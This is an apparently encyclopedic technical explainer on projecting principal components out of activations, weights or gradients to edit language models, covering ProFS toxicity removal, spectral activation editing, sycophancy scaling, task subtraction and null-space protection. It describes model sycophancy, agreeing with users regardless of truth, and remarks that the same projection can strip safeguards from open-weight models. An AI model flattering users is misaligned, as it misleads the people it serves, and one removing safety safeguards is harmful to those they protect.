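# Principal-component projection of activations and gradients for selective model editing: principles and known failure modes

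## What does it mean to project a principal component out of a model?

Principal-component projection is a technique for editing a trained neural network. An editor collects the vectors of numbers that pass through some part of the network and finds the few directions along which those vectors vary most. The editor then removes those directions, shrinks them, or prevents a change to the network from acting along them. Most of the work concerns large language models, and much of it is aimed at safety. For example, a developer may want a model to stop producing toxic text, or to forget facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, while keeping its other abilities.

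### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector at every stage of processing. These vectors have 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many of these experiments. Most of a model's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce an output vector z = Wa. Both a and z are called *activations*, meaning the vectors that a layer receives or produces for one token.

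Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks that each contain two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector they started from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the step for block ℓ as

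h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has added its part. The running sum h is the *residual stream*. Researchers say that a module "reads" from the stream when it multiplies h by an input matrix, and that it "writes" to the stream when it adds the product of an output matrix. In an MLP the first matrix reads, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and the second matrix writes. Whatever an early block has added stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, so an edit to one layer leaves the contributions of all the others in place.

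Projection removes directions instead of setting some of the 4,096 coordinates to zero because a concept may lie along any direction in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to directions, and that the dot product of an activation with such a direction approximates how strongly the concept is present. Their survey treats this hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and the justification for projection methods can be no stronger than the hypothesis itself. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, first tried zeroing single coordinates and found it too coarse, because one coordinate helps encode several things, some relevant to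 the edit and some not. Removing whole directions worked much better.

### What a training step does to a weight matrix

The *loss* measures how badly the model did on a text, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little in the direction opposite to its derivative.

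*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation step by step, starting at the model's output and working backward. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for a token is the token's predicted probability, minus one if that token is correct. For example, if a three-token vocabulary has predicted probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct, the derivative is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so raising the first score would lower the loss and raising either of the others would increase it. The chain rule carries this vector back to earlier layers through the transposed weight matrices. The vector that reaches a given layer, g = ∂L/∂z, is the *output gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output for one token.

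The weight gradient follows in a line. The weight in row i and column j multiplies input a_j and feeds output z_i only, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is g_i a_j. The full table of such products is the outer product g aᵀ. With a = (5, 1) and g = (−0.3, 0.2), its first row is (−1.5, −0.3) and its second row is (1.0, 0.2). Both rows are multiples of a, and both columns are multiples of g. Every token in the text passes through the same matrix, so the contributions add up:

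G = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

The rows of this sum are all combinations of the activations that the layer received, and its columns are all combinations of the output gradients. Katz and colleagues prove that its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, cannot exceed the number of tokens. A hundred-token prompt therefore yields a gradient of rank at most 100, whatever the size of the matrix. Sondej and Yang note that the effective rank is often even lower, because most tokens have output gradients close to zero.

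### Finding the dominant directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each. In the standard account, *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016), PCA builds new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Below, "top components" are the directions with the largest variance and "bottom components" are those with the smallest.

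Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the usual way to compute principal components. It factors any matrix X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are orthogonal unit vectors and Σ is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … Equivalently, X = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, a sum of outer products. If each row of X is one activation minus the average activation, the vectors v_i are the principal components, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a typical procedure. For each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers record the MLP's output at every token of a text collection, stack the outputs into a matrix with one row per token and 4,096 columns, subtract each column's mean, and run an SVD.

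Subtracting the mean, or *centring*, can change which direction is projected out. For example, if two tokens have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), their mean is (10, 0), and centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first principal component is then the vertical axis, and projecting it out removes the difference between the tokens. Without centring, the first singular vector is the horizontal axis, which is the direction of the mean, and its singular value is ten times the second. Projecting out this vector removes what the tokens share and keeps the difference between them.

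Real activations behave much like this toy pair. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, subtracted the activations of non-toxic sentences from those of matching toxic ones and decomposed the differences. The first singular vector equalled the mean of the non-toxic activations, which in the small model GPT-2 corresponds to commas, "the", "and" and other frequent tokens. They therefore removed the mean direction from the data before the decomposition, so that the later deletion would not affect it. Sondej and Yang also centred their vectors, but they then counted the mean as a "0th" component and filtered it out of the weight update before the others. Both methods aim to keep the edit from acting along the mean direction.

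SVD applies to the weight gradient just as well as to a table of activations, and there it yields two sets of directions for the price of one. In G = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, each v_i is a direction in the space of the layer's inputs and each u_i is a direction in the space of its output gradients. The v_i are close relatives of the activations' principal components without being identical to them. Multiplying out gives

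GᵀG = Σ_s Σ_t (g_s · g_t) a_s a_tᵀ,

and the v_i are the eigenvectors of this matrix. Tokens with large output gradients count for more, tokens with none drop out, and no step subtracts a mean. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured how far the two sets agree on text about hazardous biology. In Llama-3.1-8B the subspaces spanned by the top 50 directions of each overlapped by 65%. They also found that tracking the activations' covariance explicitly, which takes more memory, brought no gain over decomposing the weight gradient.

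Neither calculation depends on what a direction means. Huang (2026) observes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a high-variance direction inherits the make-up of the examples that produced it. A leading component may therefore reflect an artefact of the text collection rather than the behaviour the editor is targeting.

### The projector

Suppose the editor has settled on a direction v of unit length. The dot product v · a measures how far the activation a extends along v, and (v · a)v is the component of a in that direction. To *project out* v is to subtract the whole of that component:

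a′ = a − (v · a)v = (I − vvᵀ)a,

where I is the identity matrix. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (5, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 and the component is 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04). Subtracting it leaves (2.72, −2.04). The dot product of this remainder with v is zero, as it should be, and its length has dropped from about 5.1 to 3.4.

To remove several directions at once, the editor puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix V and uses the projector I − VVᵀ. The columns must have unit length and be mutually perpendicular, which PCA and SVD guarantee. With P = VVᵀ, any activation h splits into Ph, the part inside the chosen subspace, and (I − P)h, the part outside it. Applying the projector a second time changes nothing. The projector has no inverse. For example, the activations (5, 1) and (5.6, 1.8) differ only along v, and both end up at (2.72, −2.04), so a later layer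 that receives only the result computes the same output for both.

A gentler variant is to *damp* the direction by subtracting only part of the component. In the example, subtracting half of it gives (3.86, −0.52), which still points partly along v.

### Where the projection acts

The same small matrix has different effects depending on where the editor inserts it. Below, W is a layer's weight matrix and ΔW is a change that training is about to make to it.

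| Place | Operation | Effect on the direction v |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, at run time | h becomes (I − P)h | The vector passed on has no component along v |
| Output side of the weights | W becomes (I − P)W | The layer can no longer write v |
| Input side of the weights | W becomes W(I − P) | The layer can no longer read v |
| Input side of the update | ΔW becomes ΔW(I − P) | The layer responds to v exactly as before |

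A run-time projection does not change the weights. It requires extra code whenever the model runs, and the editor must choose the layers and token positions at which to apply it. Applied to the residual stream, it removes the component along v that earlier layers have added, but later layers can add it back.

An output-side edit builds the projection into the weights by replacing W with (I − P)W. Since (I − P)(Wa) equals ((I − P)W)a, this has the same effect as projecting that layer's output at run time, and the result is an ordinary model file that needs no special code. If the layer also adds a constant bias vector, the bias needs to be projected too. Uppaal and colleagues edit the second matrix of the MLP in this way. Other layers can still write v, so editing one matrix does not remove that direction from the stream.

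An input-side edit makes a layer give the same output whether or not the direction is present in the residual stream. The direction may still be there for other layers to use.

Projecting the *update* constrains the change to the layer's weights, not the weights themselves. Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so that the input v = (0.6, 0.8) produces Wv = (2.0, 0.8). Projecting v out of the input side of W would make that output zero. Subtracting a tenth of the earlier gradient g aᵀ from W, with a = (5, 1) and g = (−0.3, 0.2), instead shifts the output to (2.114, 0.724). The response to v changes even though the training example was a, because a and v are not orthogonal. If a is replaced by its projected version (2.72, −2.04) before the outer product is formed, the update satisfies ΔW v = 0. The response to v then stays at (2.0, 0.8) for any step size, while the response to a still changes.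 If the editor damps the direction instead of projecting it out, ΔW v = 0 holds only approximately.

Filtering each activation before forming the update gives the same result as filtering the finished sum, since Σ_t g_t ((I − P)a_t)ᵀ = G(I − P). Output gradients can be filtered in the same way by multiplying from the left. If Q is the projection onto a chosen set of output-gradient directions, (I − Q)G(I − P) filters both sides. Sondej and Yang filter the individual vectors, while Sondej and colleagues filter the rows and columns of the accumulated gradient, so they do not need to intervene in the forward and backward passes.

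If ΔW v = 0, the update leaves one layer's response to the part of an activation along v exactly unchanged. Real activations also have components in other directions, and the altered weights will act on those. If the update also changes earlier layers, the activations reaching this layer will be different too.

### Deleting or sparing the dominant directions

*Unlearning* means removing knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. It uses a *forget set*, examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, examples of what it should keep. *Disruption* is any unintended change in the model's behaviour on benign text or tasks. For example, Sondej and Yang found that an update computed to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France acted 84% as strongly against its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain. *Selectivity* is how much of the target an edit removes for a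 given amount of disruption.

Selective editing methods use the dominant directions in two opposite ways. Some delete them as a *target subspace*, believed to carry the unwanted behaviour, while others leave them untouched as a *protected subspace*, on the view that benign abilities depend on them. The words these directions correspond to provide evidence for both approaches. In the toxicity work of Uppaal and colleagues, the top two singular vectors in a middle layer of GPT-2 corresponded to swear words, which makes them plausible targets for deletion. When Sondej and colleagues decomposed activations on hazardous biology text, the top components corresponded to "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and some to "the", "a" and "in". Deleting those components would also remove ordinary biology knowledge and a fair amount of the model's ability to use English.

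The two findings are compatible because the decompositions started from different data. Uppaal and colleagues subtracted each non-toxic sentence's activation from that of its toxic partner. This cancels much of what the two sentences share, so the largest remaining variation has a fair chance of being toxicity. The biology activations were decomposed without this subtraction. Text about making a pathogen dangerous is still mostly English text about pathogens, and this shared content dominates the variance. Whether a top component belongs in the target subspace or the protected one therefore depends mainly on which data the editor decomposes.

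## How does deleting a behaviour's dominant directions work?

The technique is older than large language models and was first applied to word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used it on an embedding of Google News text with 300 numbers per word. Completing "he is to doctor as she is to …" by vector arithmetic gave "nurse". They took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector of each pair from the other, and ran PCA on the differences. One component explained far more of the variance than any other. They projected it out of words that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", and kept it in words that have a gender by definition, such as "grandmother". After the edit, the doctor analogy gave "physician". Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top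 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

This procedure relies on a person to pick the pairs. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to find the directions instead. Their method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projects out the directions it used, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what is left. A linear classifier could sort male-biased from female-biased words with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked pair differences. However, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time after 35 rounds.

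Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) disputes the need to remove so many, because a single projection computed from group means gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and changed other word similarities less.

### ProFS, step by step

Uppaal and colleagues applied the approach to the weights of language models and called their method ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). They tested it mainly on toxicity in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. The procedure has five steps.

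1. Collect N pairs of texts. The non-toxic member of each pair comes from Wikipedia, and a language model steered towards toxicity writes its partner.
2. At each layer to be edited, record one activation vector per text. Stack the toxic vectors as the rows of X⁺ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of X⁻, and subtract: T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻.
3. Average the rows of X⁻ to get the mean vector μ, and project its direction out of every row: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
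4. Run an SVD on T and keep the first k right singular vectors. They form the toxic projector P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ.
5. Replace the layer's second MLP matrix W with (I − P)W.

In step 3, ProFS removes only the part of each row of T⁰ that lies along μ, the direction of commas and common words. Ordinary PCA centring would subtract the average row, but ProFS keeps it because it is the average difference between toxic and non-toxic text, a large part of what the method is meant to find. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped step 3, GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 9.9%, far below anything the full method achieved. But its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so a low toxicity score is evidence of a good edit only if the model can still write.

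The editor also has to choose k, the number of directions to delete, and which layers to edit. Uppaal and colleagues first used ScreeNot, a statistical method that estimates how many singular values stand out from noise, and most often got two or three directions per layer. They then tuned k by cross-validation and settled on k = 2 for GPT-2 and k = 10 for four larger models. They warn that the method is highly sensitive to k, because deleting a wrongly chosen direction can remove useful abilities.

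The choice of which layers to edit matters just as much. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 reduced toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised it to 74.6%, and editing all 24 left it at 49.8% and made perplexity much worse. The paper gives both 11 and 15 as the first edited layer for GPT-2, but its main scores match the run that starts at 15.

### Why subtraction should isolate toxicity

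Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, a statistical description of each activation as a sum of a few hidden parts. For pair i,

x⁺ᵢ = a⁺ᵢ μ + B fᵢ + C cᵢ + noise,
x⁻ᵢ = a⁻ᵢ μ + C cᵢ + noise.

The first term is the frequent-token part, and the scalar a sets its size. The columns of B are toxic directions, and fᵢ specifies how much of each the toxic text contains. The columns of C are context directions, such as the topic. Both texts share the context cᵢ, so subtraction cancels it. Step 3 removes the μ term, leaving each row as B fᵢ (without any part along μ) plus noise. Without noise, the top k singular vectors would span the toxic directions exactly.

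Noise causes an error in the recovered projector of at most a constant times ‖noise‖/σ_k, where σ_k is the k-th singular value of the noise-free matrix. For a single toxic direction and independent random noise, the noise term grows like √N + √D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of the activation vector, while the singular value grows like √N × √D. More pairs and longer vectors should therefore both improve the estimate.

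The method's weak point is its assumption that paired texts share a context. In one published pair, one passage is about a policy of national netball associations and the other is about their withdrawal from a tournament. Subtracting such texts leaves some information about topic in the difference. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the third singular vector corresponds to words like "disclaimer" and "statement", and the fourth to "nation" and "globalization". Deleting four directions there instead of two would have removed some of the model's ability to write about politics.

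### The link to preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common training method that takes pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses and makes the preferred ones relatively more probable. Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single DPO step with the noise taken out. They analyse a model with one weight matrix, in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀ W x). Here x is the activation for the text so far and w_y is the token's output vector. The first DPO gradient is then, up to a constant, the average over all pairs of

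w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ,

where plus marks the toxic text. Substituting the factor model gives a sum that contains B, but also μ, the context directions and noise. DPO has to average the noise away over many examples, whereas SVD extracts the common directions from the differences directly. On this account ProFS should need less data.

The derivation does not quite fit the edit, because the toxic directions in the one-matrix model lie on the input side of W, while ProFS filters the output side. A measurement on GPT-2 is better evidence. Uppaal and colleagues computed the first DPO gradient G for the second MLP matrix in each layer and measured the relative size of the part inside the toxic subspace, ‖PG‖/‖G‖. This ratio was well above the ratio for a random matrix, and it rose in later layers and with more training pairs. The result supports a link to the first step of DPO, though a full training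 run takes many steps.

### What the edit achieved

To measure toxicity, the researchers prompted each model with texts known to provoke toxic replies and scored its continuations with an automatic classifier. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and capability as the average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Each cell gives the scores for the original, DPO and ProFS models.

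| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 / 36.36 / 26.83 | 29.70 / 29.86 / 32.50 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 / 36.42 / 30.40 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.23 / 65.32 / 63.59 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 / 23.96 / 26.03 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.59 / 63.66 / 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 / 45.31 / 43.49 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.57 / 51.55 / 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 / 43.67 / 37.36 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.92 / 52.46 / 52.48 |

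ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO in four of the five models, but it also left perplexity higher in four of the five. In GPT-2, perplexity rose by 9%, against less than 1% for DPO. These figures don't clearly show which method is more selective, because the two were not tuned to cause equal disruption. Average capability scores barely changed, but some individual scores fell. Mistral 7B, for example, dropped three points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The perplexity test is also favourable to ProFS, because it uses the same Wikipedia collection that supplied the non-toxic half of the pairs.

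ProFS has a clearer advantage in how much data it needs. With 50 pairs, it reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO on the same pairs left it at 47.4%. Increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 lowered toxicity with ProFS by only another 0.2 points. With five or ten pairs, the results varied greatly between random samples.

In another test, the researchers swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in a fraction of the pairs. With half the labels swapped, DPO made GPT-2 more toxic than the original, at 51.4%, while ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%. Swapping a pair changes its row t of T into −t, but the right singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, the sum of the products t tᵀ, which are the same for t and −t. For example, the rows (3, 1) and (−3, −1) both contribute the matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Swapping labels also changes which texts go into μ, but this has little effect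 because toxic and non-toxic texts have almost the same mean direction.

A drawback of this robustness is that ProFS would make essentially the same edit if every label were wrong. The decomposition finds an axis along which the paired texts differ, and the labels do not affect which end of it counts as bad. The robustness also does not extend to other kinds of bad data, such as pairs that differ in topic as well as tone.

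Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS on a broad set of human preferences. With 500 preference pairs, a language model acting as judge rated the edited Mistral 7B's answers above the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. The judge's ratings are open to question, since in one published case it favoured an edited answer that repeated "You can't, but you can certainly try" with small additions. The operation works the same way whether or not the deleted behaviour is harmful, so it can also remove safeguards from models whose weights are public.

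### Using good examples as well as bad ones

ProFS subtracts good examples from bad ones before it decomposes anything. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the two apart. For each prompt they record three activations: h for the prompt alone, h⁺ for the prompt with a good answer (for instance a truthful one), and h⁻ for the prompt with a bad answer. Averaging over n prompts gives two cross-covariance matrices,

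Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁺)ᵀ and Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁻)ᵀ.

An SVD of Ω⁺ orders the directions of h by how strongly they vary together with the good examples, and an SVD of Ω⁻ does the same for the bad ones. The method keeps the top directions of Ω⁺ and the bottom directions of Ω⁻. While the model runs, the method projects each MLP output onto each set, adds the two projections, and rescales every coordinate to its original overall size.

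The sum makes this a reweighting more than a deletion. A direction in both kept sets counts twice, a direction in only one counts once, and a direction in neither is removed. The first set therefore keeps content that varies strongly with both good and bad answers, which presumably includes most of ordinary English.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the edit raised the share that LLaMA-2-Chat-7B answered correctly from 36.96% to 39.41%, a gain of about 20 questions. Qiu and colleagues took the directions from a different dataset, so the edit was not fitted to the test questions. Using either projection alone was worse than no edit. The bad-example projection, the closest variant to plain deletion, reduced the score to 34.88%, and the good-example projection reduced it to 26.56%. Averaging the two projections without the rescaling gave 35.86%, so the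 rescaling contributes as much as the choice of directions.

Other abilities barely changed, with the score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, falling by 0.7 points. But on a test of social bias, where a flat boundary cannot separate the good activations from the bad, the linear edit gained less than one point. Qiu and colleagues then passed the activations through a nonlinear function, edited them, and passed them back through an approximate inverse. Accuracy on the bias test rose from 43.0% to 56.2%, but the score on Natural Questions, a factual test, fell from 22.8% to 14.9%. Because the inverse is not exact, every activation loses a little information.

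### Scaling a subspace instead of deleting it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Eliminating it can make a model contradict people who are correct, so Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, wanted a method that could either increase or reduce it. They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. In every prompt, the user suggests an answer that differs from the model's own, and the text ends with option A as the chosen answer. Option A is the user's answer in one prompt of each pair and the model's own answer in the other. Both prompts end with the same words, so those words cannot account for the difference in activations.

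Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference μ from the paired differences and keep the top 100 or 150 principal components, depending on the model. This is ordinary centring, and it discards the average sycophantic-minus-honest vector that a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, adds to activations in order to steer a model. The components describe how the pairs vary around that average. At run time the method splits each activation, less μ, into the part z inside this subspace and the residual r outside it, and replaces the activation with

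μ + β²z + βr.

Setting β = 1 changes nothing. Setting β = 1.5 multiplies the PCA part by 2.25 and the residual by 1.5. Across three models and three datasets, a higher β gave more honest answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with −0.12 for contrastive activation addition.

The method keeps the residual because the subspace alone carries too little of the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the subspace covers 100 of 4,096 dimensions, and the other 3,996 hold most of the information that later layers use. When Chen and colleagues dropped the residual and set β to 1.8, nearly all of Llama's output on two of the datasets was neither honest nor sycophantic. Scaling only the residual was stable but imprecise. On one dataset, lowering β this way left Gemma-2-9B honest 23.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% under the full method.

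Chen and colleagues add that the subspace is impure. Some components correspond to "reasoning" and "statement" at one end and to "indeed" and "sure" at the other, but fragments of computer code also appear. This is unsurprising because 200 centred differences span at most 199 directions, and the method keeps at least half of them.

Shrinking these components made the models more sycophantic, even though they come from contrasts between sycophantic and honest prompts. This is a warning for anyone who deletes subspaces, because an editor might well have labelled these components the sycophancy subspace and projected them out. As with the swapped labels in ProFS, PCA gives an axis without a sign, and only a behavioural test can show what shrinking it will do. The result is also sensitive to the exponent on the PCA part. Lowering it from 2 to 1.5 reduced the correlation from 0.92 to 0.32, and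 raising it to 2.5 reduced the correlation to 0.14.

### Subtracting a task from the weights

While ProFS finds its directions in activations, Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, look for them in weights. They replace a model's weights with random ones and train the layers one after another on a single task, constraining each trained matrix to rank 16. This produces a task matrix T for each layer, which they subtract from the original weights: W′ = W − T. Unlike a projection, this shifts W by a fixed amount, and adding T back reverses it exactly. Lizzo and Heck do not derive why a matrix trained from random weights should align with the original trained weights, so the support for the method is empirical.

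Related tasks share directions, so subtracting one task damages the other. To limit this, Lizzo and Heck first remove from each singular vector of T its components along the singular vectors of a related task's matrix. If the task to be removed has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the related task has (1, 0), the separated direction is (0, 0.8), which no longer overlaps with the related task. It is also shorter, so greater overlap makes the edit weaker. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an adjustable version, W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T, where T′ is the separated matrix. Setting α to 1 fully protects the related task, and setting it to 0 gives it no protection.

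Lizzo and Heck tested the method on Llama 2 70B with two overlapping tasks: GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and plain arithmetic.

| Task removed | Separated first? | GSM8K score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.483 | 0.991 |
| GSM8K | No | 0.017 | 0.633 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.087 | 0.956 |
| Arithmetic | No | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 0.461 | 0.825 |

Separation works well when the target is GSM8K, but when the target is arithmetic, it protects GSM8K by leaving most of the arithmetic ability in place. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the arithmetic subspace lies almost entirely inside the GSM8K subspace, as expected if word problems require arithmetic. If the direction to remove were (1, 0) and the related task also used (1, 0), separation would leave nothing to remove. Separation worked better on two question-answering tasks with less overlap. Removing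 NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, reduced its score from 0.778 to 0.135, while the score on Natural Questions fell only from 0.680 to 0.628. Without separation, Natural Questions had fallen to 0.263.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, later replaced the SVD with pivoted QR, a cheaper factorisation. It writes a matrix, with its columns reordered, as the product of a matrix Q with perpendicular unit columns and an upper-triangular matrix R. On an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix this took 742 seconds instead of 2,177. If P_r projects onto the columns of the related task's matrix, the edit is

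W′ = W − (I − P_r)Q R Πᵀ,

where Π reorders the columns. But Q R Πᵀ is just the task matrix T again, so the edit subtracts (I − P_r)T. As long as the editor keeps all the directions in both matrices, it makes no difference which factorisation produced them. The two methods accordingly scored almost the same, with arithmetic at 0.828 after UNLEARN and 0.813 after QR-Erase on Llama 3 70B.

The larger improvement came from editing fewer layers. Lizzo and Heck measured the size of the task matrix in each layer and applied the subtraction only where it was above average. The arithmetic score then fell from 0.995 to about 0.20 with either factorisation, while the score on MATH, a related set of harder problems, fell only from 0.505 to about 0.48. They saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-Omni, a speech model. After an edit meant to make it forget certain recordings, the model still identified the speakers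 in 52.5% of them. Restricting the edit to the selected layers reduced this to 15.7%.

Lizzo and Heck explain this by saying that task knowledge is concentrated in a few layers. That would explain why other tasks are damaged less, but it explains less clearly why a smaller edit should remove more of the target. In the ProFS results for GPT-2, editing the early layers increased toxicity, and editing every layer cancelled the benefit of editing the late ones. Subtracting a task matrix from layers where the task is barely present may likewise counteract the rest of the edit, though neither group tested this.

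## How can an edit be kept away from what the model must retain?

The editor records the activations that a layer receives on retain data, which are examples of what should stay the same. The directions these activations occupy form the protected subspace, which the editor projects out of the weight update. Any training method can supply the update.

### The null-space guarantee

Stack the retained inputs of one layer as the columns of a matrix K. Let V hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, and let P = I − VVᵀ. In this section P therefore projects onto the complement of the protected subspace. Every retained input lies entirely inside the span of V, so PK = 0. If training proposes a change ΔW and the editor applies ΔWP instead, then

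(W + ΔWP)K = WK + ΔW(PK) = WK.

The directions that P keeps are orthogonal to all the retained inputs and together form the *null space* of K, so the layer's output on every retained input stays exactly the same, however large ΔW is.

If a layer has three inputs and one output, and the retain data contain only (1, 0, 0), the projector sets the first coordinate of the update to zero. A proposed update of [2, 1, 0] becomes [0, 1, 0], which leaves the output for (1, 0, 0) unchanged, while the original update would have raised it by 2. A benign input of (0.9, 0.4, 0) resembles the retained one but was not in the sample, and the projected update shifts its output by 0.4, compared with 2.2 without the projection. The projection therefore prevents most of the damage here, but it does not guarantee an unchanged output for this input.

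For inputs it covers, the guarantee carries over from one layer to the next. If the first edited layer still gives the same outputs on a retained text, the next layer receives the same inputs, and its own projector can keep its outputs unchanged. This works only if the projection at each layer is exact and K includes the activations at every token of the text, because attention mixes information across tokens.

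### Why real projections leak

With enough retain data, K has no null space. The inputs to a layer with d inputs can span at most d independent directions, and a sample of many more than d real activations will usually contain at least a little of each. The projection P is then zero and no edit is possible. Editing methods therefore run an SVD on K, protect the top components, and allow edits in the rest.

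The singular values limit how much the edit can change the model's output on retained inputs. If the editor protects the top k directions, the unprotected part of any retained input has length at most σ_{k+1}, the largest singular value left out. The output on that input then changes by at most ‖ΔW‖ σ_{k+1}, where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length one.

Suppose K has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. Protecting the first direction leaves two for the edit and allows a leak of up to 1 per unit of ‖ΔW‖. Protecting the first two cuts the maximum leak to 0.1 but leaves only one direction for the edit. Protecting all three prevents any leak but leaves no direction for the edit. Some editing methods choose how many directions to protect by setting a threshold on their share of the sum of squared singular values. The first direction accounts for 99.0% of that sum, so a threshold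 of 95% protects one direction and a threshold of 99.5% protects two.

An ability that few of the retained examples use adds little to the singular values, so it may be among the first to lose protection.

### Origins in continual learning

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, proposed a method that stores a few examples from past tasks and computes their average gradient, g_ref, over all the network's parameters. If the new task's gradient g has a non-negative dot product with g_ref, a small step will not increase the average loss on the stored examples, and A-GEM leaves g alone. Otherwise it projects g_ref out:

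g̃ = g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref) g_ref.

With g_ref = (1, 0), the gradient (2, 1) stays as it is, while (−2, 1) becomes (0, 1). A-GEM's predecessor, GEM, had a separate constraint for each old task and solved an optimisation problem whenever a step violated one. A-GEM is much faster, but it protects only the average loss across old tasks, so one task can get worse if others improve enough to offset it.

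Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, protect each layer's outputs, as the null-space guarantee does, whereas A-GEM protects a loss. They train on the first task without constraints, then record each layer's activations on a sample of that task's data and keep enough top singular directions to capture a chosen share of the activations' total squared magnitude. During the next task, they project these directions out of the input side of every weight gradient. Afterwards, they project the stored directions out of the new task's activations, decompose what is left, and add its top singular directions to the memory.

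On ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits, this method reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 83.6% for A-GEM and 96.7% for training on all the tasks at once. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 3 points on average, compared with 14 for A-GEM. Saha and colleagues also measured the leak directly by multiplying the accumulated weight change by an old task's activations. The products clustered more tightly around zero as the threshold rose.

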